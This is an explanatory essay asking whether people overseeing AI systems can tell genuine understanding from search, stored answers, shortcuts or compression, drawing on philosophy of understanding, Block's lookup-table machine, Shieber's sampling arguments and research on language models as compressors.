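# Can Oversight Tell Search from Understanding in AI Systems?

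## What search, compression and understanding are, and why an overseer would ask

Understanding, as philosophers commonly use the word, is a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another. An AI system can give right answers without it. The system may have tried many candidate answers and kept the one that passed a check, stored ready answers, or learned a pattern that happens to hold in the cases so far. From outside, any of these can look like competence. The difference matters to an overseer, meaning a person or institution that must decide how far to rely on a system but sees only part of what it does. Examples include a hospital buying diagnostic software and a doctor reading its output for a single patient.

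Suppose two diagnostic systems each got 95 of 100 test cases right, and the next patient's illness looks like none of those cases. One system may track how the disease produces its symptoms. The other may depend on a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the cases seen but does not capture what the task was meant to test, such as inferring a diagnosis from a phrase that often appears with it in case notes. The doctor cannot choose between the systems from their test scores, which are the same.

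*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a doctor who faces this problem. Her model scored 95% on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, but she knows that shortcuts could account for much of that score. She consulted the model because her patient's case was odd. She can't rely on how it did on similar cases, because which cases are similar depends on what is causing the disease, and that is what she is trying to find out. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she needs something in the model that persists from case to case. When she asks what that might be, perhaps sensitivity to causes or success that continues when details change, she is asking about understanding, even if she doesn't call it that.

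Their opponents include people they call indifferentists, who hold that good outputs are enough, however a model reached them. The argument against this position is strongest where the doctor cannot test the answer directly. If a cheap blood test would confirm or rule out the diagnosis, she could order it without asking whether the model understands, at least for that patient.

### How understanding differs from knowledge

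A student who memorises facts from a textbook may know a lot and understand very little. This example, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, shows why philosophers who study knowledge came to treat it separately from understanding. A person can know an isolated fact, such as that it is raining, while knowing almost nothing about why (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Understanding*, 2021), whereas understanding concerns how things are connected. Zagzebski's *Recovering Understanding* (2001) treats the things we understand as structures, such as a car, a piece of music or a web of causes, which we comprehend in some way other than as a list of true statements. For the epistemologist Jonathan Kvanvig, the distinguishing feature of understanding is seeing the explanatory relationships within a body of information.

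*Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006) gives a clear example of what this seeing or grasping adds to knowledge. The gauges in a driver's car go dead, and a mechanic blames a bad ignition switch. The driver now has an excellent reason to believe the switch is the cause, but still has no idea how a switch could do that. Hearing more statements of the same kind may not help. A student can accept every line of a proof on a teacher's word without seeing how the theorem depends on any of them.

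For Grimm, the missing element is the ability to answer "what if things had been different?" questions, an idea he takes from the philosopher James Woodward. The example in *Understanding* (Grimm 2009) is a cup of coffee that spills when a woman's knee jolts the table. Someone who has only heard that the knee caused the spill may be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee, or whether the cup would have stayed upright with no knock at all. Someone who understands the spill can anticipate how changing one part of the situation would or would not change another.

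In Woodward's account, we answer such questions with general rules that describe what would happen to an effect if somebody set its cause to a different value. Some rules hold over a wider range of values than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of Hooke's law (F = −kX), under which a spring pulls back with a force proportional to its extension. The law holds for a range of extensions but fails when the spring stretches too far. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a much wider range, though it also has limits. A rule with a wider range answers more what-if questions, which is one reason to say that understanding comes in degrees. A car mechanic who can make sense of an unfamiliar type of engine understands engines better than one who can repair only familiar models.

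The philosophers disagree about other things, including whether someone can understand a subject by luck. Kvanvig holds that how a person arrives at true beliefs has no bearing on whether they understand, so a reader who happens to pick the one accurate history book off a shelf of bad ones can still understand its subject. Grimm replies that understanding cannot depend on too much luck. He imagines a blacksmith who puts chestnuts on a hot anvil and times his hammer to graze each one just as the heat bursts it. One day the anvil is cold and the hammer breaks the chestnut. A visitor who credits the hammer is right, but she would have said the same on the days when heat was the cause, so Grimm denies that she understands why the chestnut broke. He therefore counts understanding as a rich kind of knowledge. Other philosophers doubt that what-if abilities are special to understanding. Kareem Khalifa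 points out that scientists use them whenever they test one explanation against another.

Zagzebski also holds that nobody can understand something without being aware of understanding it. Grimm's counterexample is a person who finds their refrigerator warm and unplugged, and feels sure it is warm because it is unplugged. In fact, a short circuit stopped it, and someone unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. Psychologists have also found that people commonly believe they know how a helicopter takes off and then explain it wrongly. Even in people, a sense of understanding and a fluent explanation are weak evidence of understanding.

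### Search, lookup tables, compression and checkers

Search means producing many candidate answers or moves and keeping those that score or check best. For example, someone looking for the whole number whose square is 1,369 could square 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at 37. A checker is a procedure that decides whether a given answer is correct. In this example, it multiplies the candidate by itself and compares the result with 1,369. A proof assistant, a program that goes through a formal mathematical proof step by step, is a checker for theorems. Search and understanding can work together. Someone might see that the answer lies between 30 and 40, because 30 squared is 900 and 40 squared is 1,600, and that it ends in 3 or 7, because its square ends in 9. They would then have only 33 and 37 left to try.

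A second method is to look the answer up in a printed list of the first hundred squares. A list of this kind is a lookup table: a store of ready answers, one for each expected input. Written out in full, those hundred squares take up 358 digits. The phrase "the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 100" carries the same information in one line, and that is compression, the description of data in fewer bits by exploiting regularities in it. (Description length is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the data given that model.)

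The methods behave differently on inputs unlike anything in a system's training or tests, which are called out of distribution. The printed table has no entry for the root of 10,201 because it stops at the square of 100, while the search carries on past 100 and finds 101. If the input is 2, the search tries whole numbers forever without finding a root. An input can be new without being out of distribution. *Machine understanding* (2026), a review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues that draws on philosophy, psychology and computer science, distinguishes two kinds of test. The first uses questions that are absent from the training data but come from the same source, such as new photographs of chairs from the usual angle. The second uses a different kind of question, such as photographs of chairs upside down. Success on the first kind does not guarantee success on the second.

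### A table against a formula

Chen and colleagues base their discussion on two imaginary systems. Both take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP is a lookup table of past observations. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%. EQUATION loses marks because its formula leaves out air resistance, which affected the recorded observations.

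Suppose the table has entries only for whole seconds, and that the observed object fell 19.2 metres in 2 seconds, slightly less than it would have without air resistance.

| Question | LOOK-UP | EQUATION |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds (in the table) | 19.2 m, correct | 19.6 m, slightly too far |
| 2.5 seconds (not in the table) | no answer | 30.6 m, close |
| 2 seconds on the Moon | 19.2 m, badly wrong | 3.2 m, once g is set to 1.6 |

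The last row is a what-if question. EQUATION includes the strength of gravity as a single number, and changing that number changes every answer correctly. LOOK-UP has nothing that corresponds to gravity, so a user would have to fill in a new table from new observations.

LOOK-UP's lead also depends on which questions the test includes. Assume, for simplicity, that LOOK-UP is right on every time in its table and wrong on every other, and that EQUATION scores 76% on both kinds of question. LOOK-UP's score then equals the share of questions that are in its table. It leads if that share is 83% and trails if the share falls below 76%, even though neither system has changed. An overseer who sees only the two scores can't tell how much of the difference comes from the choice of questions and how much from the systems.

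Two imaginary scientists agree on all the facts about LOOK-UP and EQUATION but disagree on which understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark holds that performance on the test at least partly constitutes understanding, and so prefers LOOK-UP. Dr Decode treats performance as indirect evidence and prefers EQUATION, because its internal structure captures something about the process that generated the data, which the table contains at best implicitly. Chen and colleagues trace the disagreement to the difference between what understanding consists in and what is only evidence of it. If understanding consists in scoring well, the test result settles the matter, but if the score is only evidence, we also need to know how reliable it is for the kind of system being tested. A good mark in a bar exam is fair evidence of legal understanding in law students, because people who earn one tend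 to have relevant experience and the ability to handle new cases, but an AI system may earn the same mark without either.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence (2026)* makes the similar point that, in the wider debate, people who argue over whether current systems understand often disagree less about the evidence than about the criteria. That seems true of Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode. But the overseer's problem remains, because whether a system with a given record and structure will succeed on the next unusual case is a question of fact that doesn't depend on which doctor has the better definition.

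Zagzebski offers some support for Dr Decode's seemingly perverse preference for a system that is more often wrong. Her example is the simple rule for an object falling in a vacuum. The rule ignores the pull of everything except the Earth, so it is not strictly true, but she thinks that for most purposes it gives people more understanding than the vastly more complicated truth. Critics answer that a scientist who uses such a simplification must also know that it is one. EQUATION fails that condition, because nothing in the formula marks where it stops applying. A correct grasp of one dependence can still produce a large error where another becomes more important. Asked how far a skydiver has fallen after 20 seconds, EQUATION returns 1,960 metres, about twice the real distance, because the air has long since stopped the skydiver from gaining speed.

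### Which system, and understanding of what

Claims about machine understanding are often too vague to test. Chen and colleagues ask anyone who makes one to specify both the system and the target, meaning what the system supposedly understands. The system might be a whole class, such as large language models, or one trained model with its settings frozen. It might be that model with access to tools, the internet or a person's instructions. Or it might be the model and its tools together, in which case no single part need have the understanding. A language model allowed ten thousand attempts at a theorem, with a proof assistant to reject the failures, could prove things that the model alone would not, so the combination's success does not prove what the model itself understands. Many products sold as one model pass each query to one of several models behind the scenes, so an outsider may be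 able to make claims only about the whole product.

Testers need to be just as careful in specifying the target, meaning what the system is said to understand. If EQUATION does well on falls in a vacuum, a tester might credit it with understanding falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum. The choice matters because only the first description covers the skydiver, who falls through air.

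There are two main families of accounts of understanding. On ability-based accounts, understanding consists in what a system can do. Most testers care about success beyond the listed cases, so the question about 2.5 seconds is enough to put EQUATION ahead, though a crude version of the account would take the 83% at face value and favour LOOK-UP. It is hard to infer a general ability from a finite set of results, and Ned Block's imagined machine, which draws its replies from stored tables, makes the problem worse.

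Model-based accounts define understanding by what is inside a system. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems (2026)* gives one version, in which a system that understands a subject has an inner model, an internal representation whose structure matches the subject's, and can use that structure to make predictions. The ability to use the structure matters because a person whose brain somehow encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but who regularly misapplied it, would hardly count as understanding it. Some accounts belong to both families, including Daniel Wilkenfeld's, which treats understanding as a form of compression.

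Some philosophers add that a system's model or ability must have the right causal history, such as one that includes measurements of real falling objects. Others say that understanding sometimes requires conscious experience. An overseer can't predict whether the next answer will be right from either requirement by itself, so the overseer can set both aside.

Chen and colleagues suggest that performance may matter most for AI systems used as tools, which favours an ability-based account. A model-based account may work better when the system is itself the object of study, as when chess players try to learn from a chess program. An overseer is usually dealing with a tool and cares about its future performance, which gives even a supporter of the ability-based view some reason to look inside it. The two kinds of account may also be closer in practice than in principle. To write a fair test on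 unfamiliar inputs, a tester has to decide which features of a case matter and which changes should leave the answer the same, and those decisions already assume a good deal about the structure that a model-based account would look for.

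## The view that understanding is an ability

A teacher checks whether a pupil understands fractions by setting problems and listening to the answers. If the pupil can add fractions, say which of two is larger, find the mistake in someone else's working and explain it to a friend, the teacher has no reason to keep doubting. According to the ability view, understanding fractions is having these skills, which are not just signs of some further state inside the pupil. A broad enough behavioural test, meaning one that uses only a system's inputs and outputs, could then settle whether a machine understands.

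### What someone who understands can do

Ludwig Wittgenstein held, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), that the meaning of a word is in most cases its use in the language. According to Chen and colleagues, later philosophers extended this idea to understanding. On this view, a person understands "bottle" if they can use the word properly in different contexts, whatever is in their head. Wittgenstein himself saw "understands" as closely related to "can". In one of his examples, a pupil learning to continue a series of numbers may suddenly think of a formula and say "now I understand", but someone can think of the right formula and still apply it wrongly.

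A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), the philosopher Robert Brandom argues that a child who reports the same colour has further skills that the parrot lacks. The child can treat "red" as following from "scarlet", implying "coloured" and ruling out "green". Brandom describes this as practical mastery, a kind of know-how, because the child need not be able to state any of the rules.

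Alison Hills gives a more detailed list of abilities in *Understanding Why* (2016). Suppose an iron gate rusted because the air was damp. Someone who understands why can follow another person's explanation of the rust and give one in their own words. They can infer the rust from the damp air, and the damp air from the rust. They can do the same in similar cases, such as a bicycle in a wet shed. Grimm explains that Hills requires these abilities because taking an explanation on someone's word is not enough for understanding.

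In 2005, the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed that a scientific theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation, and that scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. For example, someone who understands the theory that a gas is a crowd of moving molecules can see, without calculating, that heating a sealed container of gas will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

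Daniel Dennett argued in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) that comprehension is built from competences and comes in degrees. On this view, if a system can explain, predict, correct mistakes and adapt to new cases, it makes no sense to ask whether it also understands, because understanding consists of such abilities.

The best argument for this position is that understanding seems impossible to fake completely. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, contrasts a cold with fluency in Italian. A boy can fake a cold because a cold has a hidden cause, and he can cough without it. But if Pietro has just talked to you for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say that he is only faking fluency to win a scholarship, because being able to talk like that is what fluency is.

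Block, the best-known critic of the view, acknowledges its appeal in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He writes that a person who feels no pain can act as if in pain, but it is hard to see how a system with no intelligence could perfectly pretend to have some. He also imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to decide that they were not intelligent because we learned that they process information quite differently from us.

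A pupil who understands fractions still understands them while asleep or sulking, so the careful version of this view concerns what a system could do if nothing interfered. A test result is then evidence of an ability, but a single result can mislead, since a system may pass without the ability or fail despite having it.

### A test for machines that do science

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) applied de Regt and Dieks's criterion to machines. They chose it because they could use it by looking at results, without inspecting anyone's methods. They do not count prediction alone as understanding. If an oracle correctly predicted every chemical reaction, scientists would still want to understand how it did so, and discovering a perfect battery material would add no understanding if chemists could not use the principles behind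 it elsewhere.

They say a machine has gained scientific understanding if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact computation and use them in a new context. The second is that it can pass its understanding on to a human expert.

From these, Krenn and colleagues derive a test. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory and its qualitative consequences to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations in various contexts, and the explanations are not trivial, they conclude that the teacher understands.

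The first condition is not purely behavioural, because "without exact computation" describes how the machine reached its answer. A referee watching a person at a blackboard can see that they did no long calculation. But a machine might simulate the gas in full within a fraction of a second and report only that the pressure rises. Its answer would read just like that of someone who had immediately understood that it would.

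The second condition has a different weakness, because a textbook can pass understanding on to its readers without understanding anything itself. The full test excludes textbooks because the referee also questions the teacher. But a student may still supply much of the insight. Krenn and colleagues describe a computer search for quantum experiments that found a design with far more entanglement (a quantum link between particles) than the researchers expected. The researchers worked out why and can now apply the principle without any computation. Krenn and colleagues class the program as a source of inspiration and credit the people with the understanding.

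Some philosophers doubt that people can pass on understanding by telling. A teacher can explain how type 2 diabetes works and the class may still not grasp it, and Hills argues that if understanding is a skill, it should be as hard to transmit as other skills. Others reply that telling works well enough when the listener already has the right background. This doubt doesn't undermine the second condition as stated, because a machine that fails to teach might still satisfy the first. But it does count against Krenn and colleagues' stronger belief that a machine that truly understands something should always be able to explain it to us, even if the machine has gone far beyond what human experts know.

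Krenn and colleagues also set aside whether the machine's explanation is true. A teacher with a coherent but false theory could therefore pass the test, which is a serious limitation for an overseer who plans to act on its answers. They reviewed the literature and surveyed dozens of scientists, but found no machine that had gained new scientific understanding by itself. This finding applies only to the systems of 2022.

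### A machine that stores every conversation

Block's objection concerns intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason, but it applies equally to understanding. It starts from Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block makes this test as demanding as he can by requiring the machine to be able to reply sensibly to anything the judge might type, including messages the judge never sends.

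Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible typed conversations is finite, though enormous. In some of them, everything one party types is sensible. A large and clever team with a very long time could in principle list all of these conversations, perhaps by deciding at each point what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and record the list on tape.

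The judge types sentence A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up. Whatever the judge types, the tape holds a sensible reply, so the machine has exactly the capacity that the ability view equates with intelligence. Yet Block writes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. The same design would work for a longer test if the tape were longer.

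Block concludes that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers, even when the answers are faultless. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius until somebody finds out his method. Block needs only the claim that at least one way of producing good answers is no sign of intelligence. He doesn't have to say that an intelligent system must work as we do, so his argument doesn't count against the Martians' intelligence.

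In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. Block had already considered one behavioural difference, that a machine with an old tape cannot discuss this week's news, and answered that an intelligent castaway cannot do so either.

John Searle makes a related argument, known as the Chinese Room, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in messages in Chinese, and the person follows the book to send back replies that a Chinese speaker could have written. Searle concludes that the person understands no Chinese, and that a computer cannot understand anything merely by running a program, because it too only manipulates symbols according to rules. His conclusion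 covers every program, whereas Block rejects one very crude way of producing answers.

The best-known answer to Searle is the systems reply, which says that the person is only one part of the room and that the understanding belongs to the whole, much as a brain can understand English though none of its cells does. Searle responded by having the person memorise the book and leave the room. The person is now the entire system and, Searle insists, still understands no Chinese. Both sides rely heavily on intuition. An overseer can leave the dispute open, because the overseer relies on the whole room rather than on the person inside it. The contents of the book are more important. A book that lists a reply to every possible conversation is a paper version of Block's tape, but one small enough to fit on a shelf must contain rules for working replies out.

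### How large the table would have to be

If the judge has only ten sensible things to say at each of 100 turns, the table needs an entry for each of 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of remarks. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if every atom could store one entry, there would be no atoms left after about the 80th turn.

Block anticipated this, and his own figure was larger. If 10¹⁵ sentences of 20 words make sense, and an hour's test uses 100 of them, the tape must hold 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He also described a smaller, branching version of the machine, in which the programmers write a single reply to each remark, so only the judge's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities. By his figures, that version still has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

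Shieber calculates how long a conversation must be before no possible table could cover it. English carries about five bits of information per word, so each extra word multiplies the number of possible messages by about 32. He assumes the universe can store 10²⁰⁰ bits, far more than the physicists' estimates he cites, which run from 10⁹⁰ to 10¹²⁰. The table would exceed that limit after about 140 words, which is less than a minute of talk. If the limit were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the judge would need around 800 words and could still finish within five minutes. By the same calculation, a terabyte is too small for a table that covers every nine-word message.

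Block has a good answer to this where definitions are concerned. If someone defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, a merely conceivable machine is enough to refute them, even if it wouldn't fit in the universe. But an overseer deals only with machines that can be built, and for those the reply from size establishes that a compact system able to reply sensibly across the whole range of possible conversations can't be a full table. It must have some way of generating answers that nobody stored.

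Block also argues that anyone who excludes oversized tables is setting a condition on how a system works inside, and so has given up the pure ability view. Shieber's calculation weakens this argument by showing that no such table could exist, which makes success in a long enough conversation evidence about what is inside the system.

Some small programs may hold a good conversation by using abstract concepts and powers of reasoning, and some of Searle's critics argue that nothing else could explain how a small program does it. But a program's size alone can't show that it uses concepts and reasoning, because a program that works by search can also be small. For example, a program that finds square roots by trial needs only a few lines of instructions and stores no roots.

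Shortcuts can be compact too. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program, about 200 lines long in the version Block describes, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so if a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it produced one of its stock questions about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore its limits, but Block suggests that a larger set of such tricks, combined with a modest number of stored conversations, might do as well as most people, who also misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject in long tests.

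The reply from size also works only if the judge can ask anything. A diagnostic program that takes 20 yes-or-no symptoms has only 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a table with an answer for each would fit easily on a phone. By testing such a program on every combination, a hospital would learn how often it is right, but not whether it looks up its answers in a table.

### From a sample of answers to an ability

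Nobody can observe a system replying sensibly in every possible conversation, so testers see a few hundred or a few thousand answers and infer the rest. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, the red part very probably covers more than half the board.

He makes the comparison exact. Suppose a system can reply sensibly to fewer than half of all possible inputs, and a tester draws k inputs at random. The probability that the system replies sensibly to more than three-quarters of them is less than e^(−k/16), where e is about 2.718. That is about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A system that passes this three-quarters threshold can therefore almost certainly reply sensibly to at least half of all possible inputs, and a lookup table covering that many would still be impossibly large.

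The calculation requires every possible input to have the same chance of selection. Testers cannot sample conversations or patients that way, because question writers choose the questions that occur to them and a hospital has records only of its own patients. Shieber himself points out that a questioner who keeps to topics a machine handles well can produce a transcript that looks convincing to any reader but proves nothing about the machine's general ability. An overseer who reads a published score without having chosen the questions is in the same position as that reader. Developers can weaken the evidence further by tuning a system to the test. Chen and colleagues note that good performance on a measure means less once somebody has optimised for it.

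Even a random sample reveals little about rare cases. If a diagnostic system fails on a kind of patient who turns up once in a thousand, 100 random trials will miss the fault about nine times in ten. But a doctor treating such a patient needs to know whether the system is reliable for that kind of patient.

In *Can Machines Think?* (1985), Dennett answers that a good questioner does not need to sample blindly. He argues that a short conversation on any subject is enough, because nothing could get through it without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. A sharp questioner can find faults faster than one who picks questions at random, by following up a weak reply. But the argument also assumes that success at one task is a sign of success at many others. As with the bar exam, that is a fair assumption about people, but testers would have to establish it for a new kind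 of machine.

Wittgenstein's example of a pupil learning a number series shows that a record of success may not establish understanding. In one version, the pupil has learned to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and has passed every test up to 1,000. Told to continue past 1,000, he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and believes he is doing the same as before. Tests up to 1,000 could not have distinguished him from a pupil who would have written 1,002.

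## The view that understanding is compression

Wittgenstein's pupil was in effect following the rule "add two up to 1,000, then add four". Most people would have guessed "keep adding two", partly because that rule is shorter. Some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have built an account of understanding on this preference for shorter rules. They hold that to understand something is to compress it, that is, to have a short description from which one can work out the details. On this account, Block's machine does not understand conversation, because its tape lists every conversation separately and so hardly compresses sensible talk at all.

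### Theories as short programs

In *Epistemology as Information Theory*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin (2005) summarized the view as "comprehension is compression". He treats a scientific theory as a computer program that prints out the facts, and the smaller the program, the better the theory. He builds on Leibniz's observation in 1686 that some equation passes through any finite set of points, even dots scattered on paper at random, so a law that fits the data means little if it has to be very complicated. Similarly, Chaitin argues, any set of facts can be printed by a program about as long as the facts themselves, but such a program explains nothing. A theory succeeds only to the extent that it takes fewer bits than the facts. Chaitin accepted that people understood things before there were computers, but said they could not measure how well they understood them.

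Chaitin also describes a limit of this measure. Anyone can show that a theory is short by writing it down, but it is much harder to show that no shorter one exists. To prove that a particular program of N bits is the shortest that produces its output, a mathematician needs a formal theory of about N bits. An overseer could therefore learn that one system compresses some records better than another, but could rarely learn how much further compression is possible.

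Chaitin's programs reproduce the facts exactly. Real measurements contain errors, so statisticians often use a version with two parts, known as minimum description length. Let L(D) be the number of bits needed to list the data D as they stand, L(M) the number needed to state a model M, and L(D|M) the number needed to state the data for someone who already has the model. The last of these covers the corrections to the model's answers. The model compresses the data if

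L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose somebody records how far an object has fallen at 1,000 regular moments and uses 20 bits for each distance. The list takes 20,000 bits. A simple formula for falling objects takes 200 bits to state, and each of its answers needs a 5-bit correction, so the total is 200 + 5,000 = 5,200 bits. A more detailed formula that includes air resistance takes 3,000 bits, but each of its answers needs only a 2-bit correction, so the total is 3,000 + 2,000 = 5,000 bits.

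| Description | Model | Each distance | Total for 1,000 distances | Total for 100 distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | none | 20 bits | 20,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| Simple formula | 200 bits | 5 bits | 5,200 bits | 700 bits |
| Detailed formula | 3,000 bits | 2 bits | 5,000 bits | 3,200 bits |

With 1,000 distances, the detailed formula gives the shortest total description by a small margin. With 100, its description is longer than the plain list, because the formula saves fewer bits on the distances than it takes to state. A lookup table is never shorter than the list, because it needs no corrections but takes as many bits as the list itself. Counting the model's length also discourages overfitting, which is mistaking accidents in the data for regularities, because a formula that fits every measurement error has to be long.

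Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) defines understanding in these terms. One person understands an object better than another, in a given context, to the extent that the first person can unpack a representation of the object into more information of a kind useful in that context. The representation must be accurate and have a shorter description length than the other person's. The information it generates must include some about what is relevant in the context.

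Wilkenfeld's main example is a logic student the night before an exam. She may have memorised a proof of 20 or 30 steps that her teacher could not recite, but the teacher remembers a few basic facts and rules and can rebuild that proof and many others from them. One of Wilkenfeld's fellow graduate students did memorise a long proof, and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step. But memorising does not rule out understanding. Someone who knows the multiplication table by heart may also know how to get each entry by repeated addition, and an AI system could likewise hold both stored answers and a rule for producing them.

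The definition applies only to persons, which matters for AI. Someone could compress a proof by noticing that certain symbols tend to occur in a row, but this would bring no insight into the proof. Wilkenfeld answers that people could hardly remember a proof that way, so the compressions they actually use tend to be the ones that bring understanding. He adds that it would be a fine way for a computer to store a proof. By his own account, then, the link between compression and understanding depends partly on the limits of human memory, and it may not hold for a machine without those limits.

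He also accepts an awkward result about overfitting. His example is 22 points that roughly follow a simple curve. A much more complicated curve may describe those points in fewer bits than the simple curve plus a list of its errors. He concedes that the complicated curve then gives more understanding of those 22 points alone. The simple curve is better for understanding how the points fit into the wider world, because it predicts future data better.

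### Why a predictor is also a compressor

Anyone who can predict data can also compress it, because an expected outcome takes fewer bits to encode than a surprising one. The surprisal of an outcome is −log₂ P, where P is the probability the predictor gave it. An outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one the predictor was certain of has a surprisal of 0 bits.

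Suppose nine days in ten are dry in some town. A forecaster who gives dry weather a probability of 0.9 every day has a surprisal of 0.15 bits on a dry day and 3.32 bits on a wet one, which averages about 0.47. A record of 1,000 days then takes about 470 bits to encode, while someone who treats wet and dry as equally likely needs 1,000. A forecaster who has it backwards, and gives dry weather a probability of 0.1, needs about 3,000, so confident wrong predictions are worse than treating both outcomes as equally likely.

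Arithmetic coding uses such forecasts to turn the weather record into a file. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the forecast, so "dry" gets 0 to 0.9 and "wet" gets 0.9 to 1. If the first day is dry, the encoder keeps 0 to 0.9 and divides that in the same way. If the second day is wet, it keeps the top tenth, from 0.81 to 0.9. After the last day, the encoder writes, in binary, a number from the remaining interval. A likely record leaves a wide interval, so the encoder needs few digits to pick out a number in it. The file's length is within a bit or two of the sum of the surprisals. Anyone with the file and the same forecasts can repeat the divisions and recover the record.

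Conversely, a compression program can be turned into a predictor by adding each possible next symbol to the text so far and measuring how much longer the compressed file becomes. The symbol that adds the least length is the most likely, and each extra bit halves the probability.

A language model is a predictor in this sense. In the first stage of training, developers adjust it to give higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next at each point in a huge body of text. This is equivalent to reducing the number of bits the text would take up if it were compressed using the model.

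The computer scientist Marcus Hutter regards compression as a measure of intelligence and pays for a contest to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the record is about 110 megabytes, roughly a ninth of the original. In the prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, Hutter gives the example of a thousand digits that begin 14159. Someone who recognises them as digits of π can shorten the sequence and predict what comes next, neither of which is possible for someone who takes the digits for random.

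In Hutter's argument about understanding, twelve words are missing from a passage about web pages. A reader who knows no English can only guess that some gaps repeat nearby words. An English speaker can fill in "two" before "types" by counting the types listed afterwards, and an expert on the subject can also fill in technical terms. The more readers understand, the more words someone can delete without loss. Hutter concludes that a program that restores text as well as a person does should count as having the same understanding.

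Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar claim in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023. He said that a system has to understand "the underlying reality" that produced the next token to predict it well. People's thoughts, feelings and ideas produce the statistics of text, so he argued that a system cannot compress those statistics without understanding what lies behind them. In a talk that year, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, he explained how learning from one body of data could help with another. A good enough compressor that receives two files together will use patterns in the first to shorten the second. The bits it saves, compared with compressing the files separately, measure the structure they share.

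The argument depends heavily on what "well" and "good enough" mean. A perfect predictor of detective novels would have to identify the culprit, but a good one might get most of its score from grammar and common phrases. In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it "much more deeply". He did not withdraw his earlier claim, but if he was right about the models of 2025, their excellent next-token prediction had not given them the depth he meant.

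### Counting the size of the model

The best-known test of language models as compressors is now dated, because it used models from 2022 and 2023. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale pieces of photographs, and recorded speech. They used ordinary compression programs, and also language models paired with arithmetic coding. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The last column includes the size of the program or model itself in the compressed size.

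| Compressor | Text | Photographs | Speech | Text, counting the compressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| Small language model (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model trained mainly on text, compressed photographs better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, an audio program that reduced speech to about 30% of its original size. (The abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for photographs and 16.4% for speech.) Delétang and colleagues attributed this to the model's ability to learn patterns from the data it is given. The small model, which they had trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of photographs and speech because, like the backward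 forecaster, it assigned high probabilities to wrong predictions.

They also ran the conversion in reverse. They gave gzip and Chinchilla the left half of each row of a photograph and had them fill in the right half. Neither produced a coherent picture, but gzip's was much noisier.

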